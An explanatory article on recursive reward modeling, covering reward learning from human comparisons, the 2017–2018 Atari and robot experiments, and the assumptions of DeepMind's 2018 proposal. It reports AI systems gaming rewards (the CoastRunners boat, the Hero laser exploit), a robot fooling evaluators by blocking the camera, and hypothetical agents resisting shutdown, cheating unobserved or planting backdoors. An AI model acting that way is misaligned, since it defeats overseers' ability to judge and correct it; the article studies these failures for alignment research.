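# Recursive reward modeling as a research agenda for aligning AI agents

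## Background: learning a goal from human judgment

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) agents to behave as their users intend. Leike, Krueger and four colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced it in November 2018 in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they called the problem of building such agents the agent alignment problem. In ordinary reward modeling, a user judges an agent's behavior, a neural network learns to predict those judgments, and the agent trains to get favorable predictions. The recursive version is meant to extend this to work that the user cannot judge alone, by having agents that have already learned simpler tasks help with the judging.

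### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

The proposal builds on reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a web browser. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, say), takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Training adjusts the policy toward whatever collects the most reward over time. Most algorithms count later rewards for somewhat less, so the quantity they maximize is the expected value of

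$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

A reinforcement learning agent's only information about what its designer wanted is its reward. This is rarely a problem in games, because an Atari game has a score and a game of Go has a winner. Answering emails, writing software and running a business have no such built-in measure of success. Leike and colleagues note that the objective of such a task is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants it done.

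Writing a reward function by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which combination of pixels and joint angles amounts to a properly scrambled egg. A designer can write a simple reward function that roughly tracks the goal, but the agent will then maximize that function, often without satisfying the designer.

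### The racing boat and Move 37

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of this, in which OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The point of the game, as most people understand it, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in a wide circle timed to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

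Circling was the better way to earn points, so the learning algorithm had not failed. Such behavior is usually called reward hacking, which means getting more reward than the designer intended by exploiting an error in the reward or interfering with how it is produced.

An agent could be forbidden to do anything no sensible person would do, but that repair would also rule out good decisions that look like mistakes, such as AlphaGo's move 37. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, as DeepMind's founder recalled ten years later (Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*). Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About a hundred moves later the stone was exactly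 where AlphaGo needed it, and AlphaGo won the game. Hassabis calls the move decisive, which may be a little strong, since *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a computer scientist's account of the match, cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterward.

Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 proposal, compared the two cases in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Both systems did something a human would not have done, but in Leike's view they differed in the goal of the task. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was what everyone wanted from it, while the boat was rewarded for hitting targets, which nobody cared about for its own sake.

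So we cannot tell from an agent's behavior alone, however strange, whether it is welcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place Move 37 and reward hacking at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell where a given solution falls. They add that errors in the reward matter more as agents improve. A weak algorithm may never find the loophole in a slightly wrong reward and may stumble into roughly the intended behavior, but a strong one finds the loophole.

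### Training a reward model on comparisons

If nobody can write the reward down, a person could in principle watch the agent and score each step, but this is impractical when reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as it can. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore used human judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which then supplies the reward at every step. They first tested this method on simulated robots and Atari games.

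The judgments are preference comparisons. The user watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and says which is better or that they are equally good. If the user cannot compare them, the pair is thrown out. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than give them absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

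The remaining step is to get from "this one is better" to a number. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two clips, and r̂(o, a) for the reward that the model predicts for taking action a after observation o. The predicted probability that the user prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

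This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to infer scores from pairwise choices. Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely the stronger one is to win. Here the clips correspond to players, and the user's choice between two clips corresponds to the result of a game.

Training compares these predictions with what the user actually chose and penalizes the difference. Write p for the predicted probability that the user prefers the first clip, and y for the user's answer: 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second, one half for a tie. The loss is then

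$$L = -\sum \big( y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p) \big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons collected so far, each with its own p and y.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 over the first clip and 1.0 over the second. The predicted probability that the user will prefer the first clip is then e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is about 0.73. If the user does prefer it, this comparison adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If the user picks the second clip, it adds −log 0.27, or 1.31. In either case, training changes the network to make the user's actual answer more probable, and it changes the network more when that answer was the less expected one.

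The user judges each clip as a whole and never says which moment in it was good. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), each clip covered 25 steps. The reward model has to assign a reward to each step so that the totals for the clips fit a few thousand such judgments.

Totals of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73%, because the formula uses only the gap between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A predicted reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sensible checks on a reward model are whether it predicts comparisons outside its training data, whether its stated probabilities are accurate, and how an agent trained on it behaves.

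People also misclick and lose attention, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the user answers at random. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however much the clips differ in predicted reward. Without an allowance like this, one careless answer on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss and change the model too much.

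A deeper assumption is that a single reward function lies behind the answers. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong restriction, because people want different things and one score may not represent them faithfully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people also compare under time pressure and may reward a confident but wrong answer. A reward model trained on such data learns to predict approval, including mistaken approval, rather than quality. The Bradley–Terry objective is still the most common one for training reward models, and developers of language models use it with pairs of written responses instead of video clips.

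In the 2017 setup, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and updates its policy to earn more predicted reward. The user compares pairs of clips from the agent's recent behavior. The reward model retrains on every comparison so far, and the updated model supplies the agent's next rewards. With this online feedback, the user keeps seeing the agent's current behavior and can mark down a newly found loophole. Clark and Amodei had guessed in 2016 that a very small amount of evaluation might have stopped the boat from circling.

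### Who works out which action mattered

Clark and Amodei also suggested training the agent to imitate demonstrations by a person playing the game. Most people would try to finish the race, so the agent would too. Demonstrations and judgments both convey a goal, but the user has to perform the task to demonstrate it and only has to evaluate the agent's behavior to judge it.

The difference lies in credit assignment, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes. They trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Feedback usually comes long after the decisions that led to it and tends to carry little information about causes, which makes it hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one. When a Go player wins after two hundred moves, for example,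 the result doesn't show which moves won the game.

To give a useful demonstration of a task, a person must already know the right actions. The same is true of a user who rates individual actions by how good they are in the long run. Some tasks are too hard for anyone to demonstrate, and Christiano and colleagues give the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Ibarz and colleagues argue that even when people can demonstrate a task, an agent that only imitates them cannot perform much better than they do.

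In reward modeling, the user judges results, and the reinforcement learning algorithm has to discover which actions lead to them. In the 2019 interview, Leike gives the example of being unable to do a backflip but able to tell from a video whether an agent has done one. An agent trained on such judgments could become better at the task than the person judging it. This depends on results being easier to judge than to produce, one of the two assumptions behind the 2018 proposal.

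Judging is a slow way to communicate, though. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time, which is partly why they also used demonstrations. Judgments also depend on what the user sees. The professionals who watched Move 37 thought it was an error, and a user comparing short clips of that game might well have rated the move poorly. Someone shown the finished game would not have had this problem. For many tasks, the result that needs judging comes late or takes a long time to inspect.

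### The scalable oversight problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had already named this difficulty scalable oversight. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose designers want, roughly, that a user who spent a few hours inspecting the office would be happy with the work. Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals are only partly right, because the floor looks equally tidy whether the robot threw away a stray candy wrapper or a stray cellphone.

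Amodei and colleagues framed this as a research problem they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers evaluate it on all of them. In the version they found most interesting, the agent can request the reward when it would learn the most from it. A cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a long inspection fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt is an easier but rougher substitute. It would also have to learn when those substitutes stop working. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's first reaction no longer predicts the result of a thorough inspection, so a robot trained on occasional thorough inspections should learn to avoid doing this.

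"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several approaches to training agents with limited human oversight. The first is to train a model to predict the reward, and reward modeling is a version of this. Another is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent gives parts of a task to sub-agents and rewards them for completing those parts. The paper observes in a footnote that the sub-agents might then act against the top-level agent's real goals, much as the top-level agent might act against the human's.

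In the 2016 statement, the user could judge the work given enough time, but has too little time to judge all of it. The term has since widened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contrasts the 2016 definition with one from 2022, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A reward model can use a few hours of good human judgment to guide a very long training run, but if the user would misjudge the work even after careful inspection, the reward model will learn that misjudgment.

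## 2017–2018: first tests in simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested reward modeling in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task and game already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used afterward to measure the agent's performance.

Atari games show the score on the screen, so the researchers covered it up to hide the reward from the agent. They also removed signals that the agent had lost a life or that its robot had fallen over, because an agent can partly work out the task from those signals alone.

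Most of the people giving feedback were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and picked the clip "in which better things happen", judging only what they saw in the clip. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the better clip was the one where the robot's center moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Before judging an Atari game, the contractors played it themselves for five minutes. A comparison took three to five seconds on average, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

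On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the experiments with a simulated annotator, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. They suspect that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behavior that usually comes just before a reward.

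Human comparisons were usually somewhat less useful than simulated ones, and at worst about half as useful. They were clearly better only for Ant, a four-legged robot. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this helped it learn to move.

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons did as well or nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved a lot but never matched those trained on the real score. With human feedback, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, however, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system failed to work at all in Q\*bert and Breakout.

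In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. The contractors favored any progress toward overtaking, which gave the agent a useful signal much earlier. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences from the simulated annotator's results mean little.

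### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues also tried three tasks that had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves. In the best known, the Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In the game Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons, although the normal score rewards overtaking them.

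The backflip agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Nine hundred pairs of clips, each a second and a half long, come to 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of that experience. In the Atari experiments the share was about half a percent. (The abstract of the published version by Christiano and colleagues says about 0.1%, while another version says less than 1%, which fits these numbers better.)

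OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one trained on comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

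### Adding demonstrations

In some Atari games, the 2017 method had very little useful data to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent that starts out acting at random almost never scores, so its clips all look much alike and comparing them gives the reward model almost no information. Ibarz and colleagues therefore began training their agents with demonstrations. In 2018 they tested this combination of demonstrations and comparisons on nine games, six from the earlier study and three chosen because they are hard to explore.

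An expert game tester first recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate these demonstrations and then played on its own. An annotator compared 500 pairs of 25-step clips from this early play, and the reward model trained on the comparisons. The agent then trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.

After this preparation, the usual loop of play, comparisons and retraining ran for 500 rounds. In each round the agent played for 100,000 steps, for a total of 50 million, and the annotator compared pairs of clips picked at random from that play. The annotator made fewer comparisons per round as training went on, for a total of 6,800 on the full schedule. This would take a person about nine hours at the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, 750 comparisons an hour. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many comparisons.

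In most runs the annotator was again a program with access to the true score. In some runs the researchers also generated comparisons automatically, by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration clip as better.

Demonstrations made a large difference in four games. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 comparisons without them. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the tester was not very good at the game.

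### Results against imitation and against the tester

Ibarz and colleagues compare their method with an agent that only imitated the demonstrations, but they count the wins over this baseline in different ways. The abstract gives seven games out of nine. In the results section, the method wins in eight games and loses in Private Eye. It wins in every condition in six of those eight games, and only in some conditions in the other two. The discussion gives seven again, this time for about 1,000 comparisons, so the counts may refer to different amounts of feedback, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

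The table compares the tester's best episode with the results of two agents. The first agent trained on a reward learned from the full schedule of simulated comparisons plus the automatic ones. The second used the same learning algorithm but trained on the game's true score. All the numbers come from Ibarz and colleagues.

| Game | Tester's best episode | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
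|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in two games, Pong and Enduro. Superhuman here means better than the tester, who lost at Pong by eight points on average, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. But it does show that an agent can learn from demonstrations and then surpass them.

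Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) counted a third game, Breakout, where the agent narrowly beat the tester's best episode. They were presenting a competing method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, and stressed the six games in which the agent fell short, often by a wide margin.

The learned reward explains only part of that. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on the true score also scored far below the tester, so most of the gap must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. In Seaquest, the learned reward hurt performance much more. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, and it earns far more for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. A comparison shows only which clip is better, so 10 points against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100. The reward model therefore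 failed to capture how much the divers were worth, and the agents never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute this to the small penalty they had set for the end of a game. Agents lost less from the penalty than they gained from the extra time to shoot while staying underwater.

In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made the agent perform much worse than one trained by imitation alone. Points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, and the simulated annotator rates those pairs as ties. The automatic comparisons fixed much of the problem, presumably because they gave the reward model many pairs with a clear winner. With them, the agent reached 52,000 points, more than the agent trained on the true score.

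### People and the simulated annotator

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with human contractors, using the full feedback schedule and half of it. In most games, the contractors' feedback worked about as well as the simulated annotator's. It was better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Careless answers explain only part of this. The contractors got between 5% and 10% of comparisons wrong. When the researchers added random mistakes to the simulated answers, error rates of this size seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

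The other reason is that people were teaching a slightly different goal. In Pong and Breakout they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also tended to favor clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, probably to encourage it, but this left the agent stuck in places where it repeated the same useless moves.

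In 2017 this kind of coaching had helped Ant to walk and the Enduro agent to overtake. From these two studies, it seems hard to predict whether a well-meant hint will help or do harm. The game score is also an imperfect measure of this, because an agent that avoids dying is partly doing what its users asked, even if it scores badly.

The peer reviewers of Ibarz and colleagues were concerned about the heavy use of a simulated annotator. One feared that it was just giving the agent a learned copy of the game's own reward, which would weaken the claim that the method works without that reward. Another doubted that it could stand in well for a person, who may not notice the difference between 23 points and 24. The Q\*bert results partly address the second concern. People missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but over 1,000 steps the reward model trained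 on their answers still tracked the true score well.

### Frozen reward models and the Hero exploit

In both studies the researchers also tested what happens without online feedback.

In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play, so this failure is not very surprising.

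Ibarz and colleagues also took the final reward model from their most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, even though the reward model had learned from comparisons collected over a whole successful run. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising during training while the true score collapsed.

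Jan Leike explained the Hero case in the Future of Life Institute interview. The player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. The agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so that the shot went the other way. The reward model predicted a high reward because the shot seemed about to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could repeat this many times.

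In 2017, the learned reward had helped by giving credit for behavior that usually comes just before a real reward. This guides an agent well early in training, as long as the real reward follows. In Hero, the same property caused a failure, because the agent learned to collect the early credit without ever killing the spider. Ibarz and colleagues note that their reward models matched the true score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and that agents could exploit this imprecise timing.

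Online feedback helped because annotators could mark an exploit down once it showed up often in the clips. Leike, Martic and Legg point out that without further feedback, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged. Some of these estimates are too high, and reinforcement learning then steers the agent toward the situations whose rewards are overestimated. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score dip temporarily during online training as the predicted reward rose, especially when the annotators' answers contained mistakes, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

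"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" concludes that keeping a human in the loop is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a simulated annotator, whose feedback is based on the true score and so isn't affected by a shot that only looks as if it will hit. Human annotators can correct an exploit only after they recognize it.

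### Rewards from instructions and examples

Reward models can also be trained on feedback other than comparisons. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) used written instructions together with examples of the finished result. They wrote the instructions, such as "put a red circle above a blue square", in a simple formal language, and their agent followed them by moving colored blocks around a small grid.

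The reward model took an instruction and a picture of the grid as input and estimated the probability that the instruction had been carried out. Its positive examples were a fixed collection of instructions paired with correct final states, and its negative examples were states the agent had recently reached. The agent got a reward of 1 when this probability was above one half, and 0 otherwise.

As the agent improves, more of its states are correct, but the reward model still learns to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues dealt with this problem by ranking the agent's states by how correct the reward model rated them, throwing out the top 75%, and using only the rest as negative examples. When they threw out fewer, performance began to fall after 100 to 200 million steps.

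With 990 possible instructions about the positions of blocks, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, while the best agent trained on a hand-written reward reached 99.9%. The method worked equally well on instructions that the researchers had held back from training. But the agent succeeded only 60% of the time with 8,000 examples, and the best results took more than 100,000.

The second task was to build shapes out of blocks, and the researchers wrote no reward function for it. They checked 200 attempts by eye and judged 58% correct. The agent succeeded in 92% of attempts when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, but in 24% when four blocks of another color were in the way.

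They also reused a frozen reward model, which worked better than it had in Atari. After training, they changed the rules so that the agent could no longer move red squares. Success on instructions involving red squares fell from 98% to 52%, and further training with the frozen reward model raised it to 69.3%. The instructions still meant the same thing, so the reward model remained useful even though the agent's old way of carrying them out no longer worked. Leike and colleagues cite this result in the 2018 proposal as evidence that an agent can sometimes recover from a change in its surroundings if its reward model is still sound. The recovery was only partial, and a small grid probably offers fewer loopholes than an Atari game.

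No person gave feedback during this training. A program generated the example states, although Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that people could supply labeled pictures instead.

### What people could judge unaided

Leike and colleagues cite the three studies as evidence that agents can learn from a reward model without gaming it. This is a reasonable conclusion for similar tasks, as long as people keep giving feedback. But people could judge performance on all these tasks without help. A contractor with a two-sentence description could usually tell within seconds which clip was better, and anyone can see whether four blocks form the right shape.

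Even so, OpenAI describes one simulated robot that fooled its evaluators. It was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do so because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the evaluators were missing.

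Leike and colleagues name several things that would be much harder to evaluate than simulated robots or Atari games, including machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein and the effect of a new gene on an ecosystem. The 2017 and 2018 experiments involved nothing of this kind, and none of them used a trained agent to help a person with evaluation.

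## November 2018: the proposal and its two assumptions

In the 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues define the agent alignment problem in the usual reinforcement learning setting, except that the environment supplies no reward. Instead, the user can communicate with the agent by any means, including demonstrations, scores, comparisons and explicit objectives. A solution is a policy that behaves as the user intends.

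Nobody could find such a policy by studying the environment alone, because two people with identical inboxes may want different emails answered and would then need different agents.

The difficulty of the problem depends on the task and the agent. More complex tasks require the agent to know more about what the user wants. An agent with a web browser can do more than one with only a robot arm, and cleaning a room offers more opportunities for damage than choosing music. A stronger agent is more likely to surprise its user with unwanted behavior, but it may also be better at avoiding dangerous situations.

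### What a solution should achieve

Leike and colleagues want a solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable method keeps working as agents improve, up to superhuman performance in many domains. An economical one produces aligned agents that cost no more and perform no worse than other agents, so that nobody has a reason to build unaligned ones. A pragmatic one need not solve every safety problem, just as physicists understand physics well enough to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces. The researchers also ask only for enough trust in an agent to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones, not for complete trust.

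That is a fairly weak requirement, because a new agent could be better aligned than its predecessor but also more dangerous if it can do more. Leike later relaxed the demand for scalability as well. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was head of alignment at OpenAI, he did not expect recursive reward modeling to scale indefinitely. He thought it only had to scale far enough to supervise AI systems doing a lot of alignment research.

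### Separating what from how

The proposal splits the problem in two. The reward model learns from the user what to achieve, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues list several advantages of this split. The Atari experiments had already shown that the user needs to judge only a small share of the agent's behavior and does not have to work out which actions led to a good result. Another advantage is that developers can switch to a more capable agent when learning algorithms improve, although the new agent would probably need fresh feedback, because some agents did badly with frozen reward models.

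The fourth advantage is that developers can tell a bad reward model from a bad policy. The Atari researchers could trace failures to the learning algorithm in Montezuma's Revenge and to the reward model in Hero, but only because they had the true score. Without a true score, developers have to work out what the reward model has learned, which is hard because it is itself a neural network.

### The argument that a suitable reward exists

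Leike and colleagues hope that a correct reward would remove what they call design specification problems, in which the agent has an incentive to do something its user does not want. It might prevent people from switching it off, damage things unrelated to its task, cheat when nobody is watching, escape its containment or create unaligned agents. Such behavior is hard to define formally, but people have an intuitive sense of it. The researchers therefore expect that a reward model could learn to penalize it.

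They justify this ambition with a short proof. Call the full record of an agent's observations and actions its history, and let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all these failures. Every few steps, the agent gets a reward if its history so far belongs to H, and otherwise it gets nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the reward is 1, that it comes at every step, and that a history which has left H never gets back in. An agent that always stays in H then collects the largest possible total:

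$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

When γ is 0.9, this is 10. A policy with any chance of leaving H has a lower expected reward, so the optimal policies are those that stay in H with probability 1.

Leike and colleagues require only that H is not empty, but the proof strictly needs a policy that is certain to stay in H. If a random event can spoil the outcome whatever the agent does, no policy can guarantee a history in H, even if H contains many.

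The proof shows that if an agent can reliably behave as intended, some reward function makes that behavior optimal, but it doesn't show how to find that function. A programmer who could write a test for membership in H would already have a formal definition of aligned behavior, and the reason for learning a reward function is that nobody has such a definition.

As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, the proof also leaves several practical questions open. The reward model may lack the capacity to represent the function. The 2017 model scored one observation and one action at a time, whereas membership in H can depend on everything the agent has done. Learning the function may take more feedback than people can give. The model must also be right about histories that nobody has judged, and the frozen Hero model failed on such histories.

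Finally, the trained agent has to end up close enough to H. If an agent behaves perfectly except for a 1% chance of leaving H after ten steps, its expected reward is about 9.97 out of 10. Training might never remove such a small shortfall, even if the agent disables its off switch in that 1% of cases. This reward also gives no partial credit, so an agent that always goes wrong early would learn little about how to do better.

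### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, even though this involves many vague concepts. Machine learning has also handled vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it had enough labeled examples. Some intentions may have no simple formal definition, in which case they can only be learned. The researchers know that neural networks do poorly on unfamiliar inputs and can be fooled by small, deliberate changes to an input, but they consider these problems relevant to the assumption and compatible with it.

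The comparison with cats and dogs leaves out that a reward model has to judge an agent trained to get high scores from it, whereas images are not usually optimized to fool a classifier. Leike conceded in 2022 that it had been unclear whether optimizing for fuzzy goals would work well in practice, even if learning them is in theory much like learning to recognize a cat. By then he was more confident, partly because large language models already have detailed knowledge of human preferences.

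The second assumption is that for many tasks people want to solve, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior." "Easier" can mean less work, fewer insights or lower computational difficulty. If the assumption holds, agents trained on simpler tasks can help evaluate harder ones, which the recursive part of the proposal requires.

### When judging is easier than doing

Leike defended the second assumption at length in 2022 with examples from ordinary life. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning. Buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers evaluate their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be essentially random. Most computer science researchers also believe that many problems are harder to solve than to check, which gives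 the assumption some theoretical support.

These examples are not a fair sample, though. Leike says that a sport is worth watching only if the audience can follow it, so popular sports are bound to fit the assumption. He contrasts smartphones with nutritional supplements, which buyers can't reliably judge because finding out what a pill contains takes expensive laboratory equipment. As a result, the market is full of poor supplements.

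His figures for academic research are a better test. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree a little over 60% of the time. The reviews therefore contain information, but less than one might infer from the 77%. The committees agreed 94% of the time about accepting the most highly rated papers. Even this figure doesn't measure how often they were right, because two committees can make the same mistake.

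### When judging is as hard or harder

Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that evaluating an outcome is not easier than producing it when a task has very few possible outcomes, as with yes-or-no questions. If an agent says "yes" when the user asks whether a bridge will hold, the answer contains nothing to inspect, so the user has to work it out independently. They proposed asking the agent for an explanation as well, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

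This works if a good explanation exists and the user can follow it. Leike discusses a hypothetical case in which both conditions may fail. An AI system predicts biological processes in great detail and uses its predictions to design a drug, but it cannot explain those predictions to people. Even with an equally capable assistant, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without testing it on humans, and the tests would miss very slow side effects.

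For cases like this, Leike proposes rejecting work that comes without evidence. An assistant can at least point out that the evidence is missing. He admits that people would then reject good work along with the bad and might have to do some tasks themselves.

He also lists tasks that are easier to do than to judge. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but recognizing the encrypted file as a picture of a dog is very difficult.

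Code is a more practical worry. If a reviewer suspects that some code contains a hidden attack, it isn't safe to test the code by running it, and Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw. A malicious system could also plant a backdoor (a hidden way to make a program misbehave) in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss the backdoor.

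AI assistance can make the reviewer's job easier. In a 2023 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Leike pointed out that checking a suspected bug is much easier than finding all the bugs. But confirming one bug doesn't rule out others, which matters if a single hidden flaw could be dangerous.

According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), checking a solution used to be easier than generating one, but coding agents have reversed this: they now generate complex solutions easily, and checking them reliably has become the harder problem. This does not refute the second assumption, which compares how hard it is for the user to judge the work with how hard it would be to teach the behavior directly. Judging can be easier for the user than teaching and still take the most effort of any step, once an agent can produce the work with almost none.

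### Can people judge alignment research?

The assumption matters most for alignment research, since Leike wants AI systems to do most of this work while people evaluate it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that people may fail at this evaluation even if the systems are not trying to sabotage the research. The paper borrows Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy tasks, where experts can reasonably disagree about the quality of the result. People judge well on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but the paper is concerned with those on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

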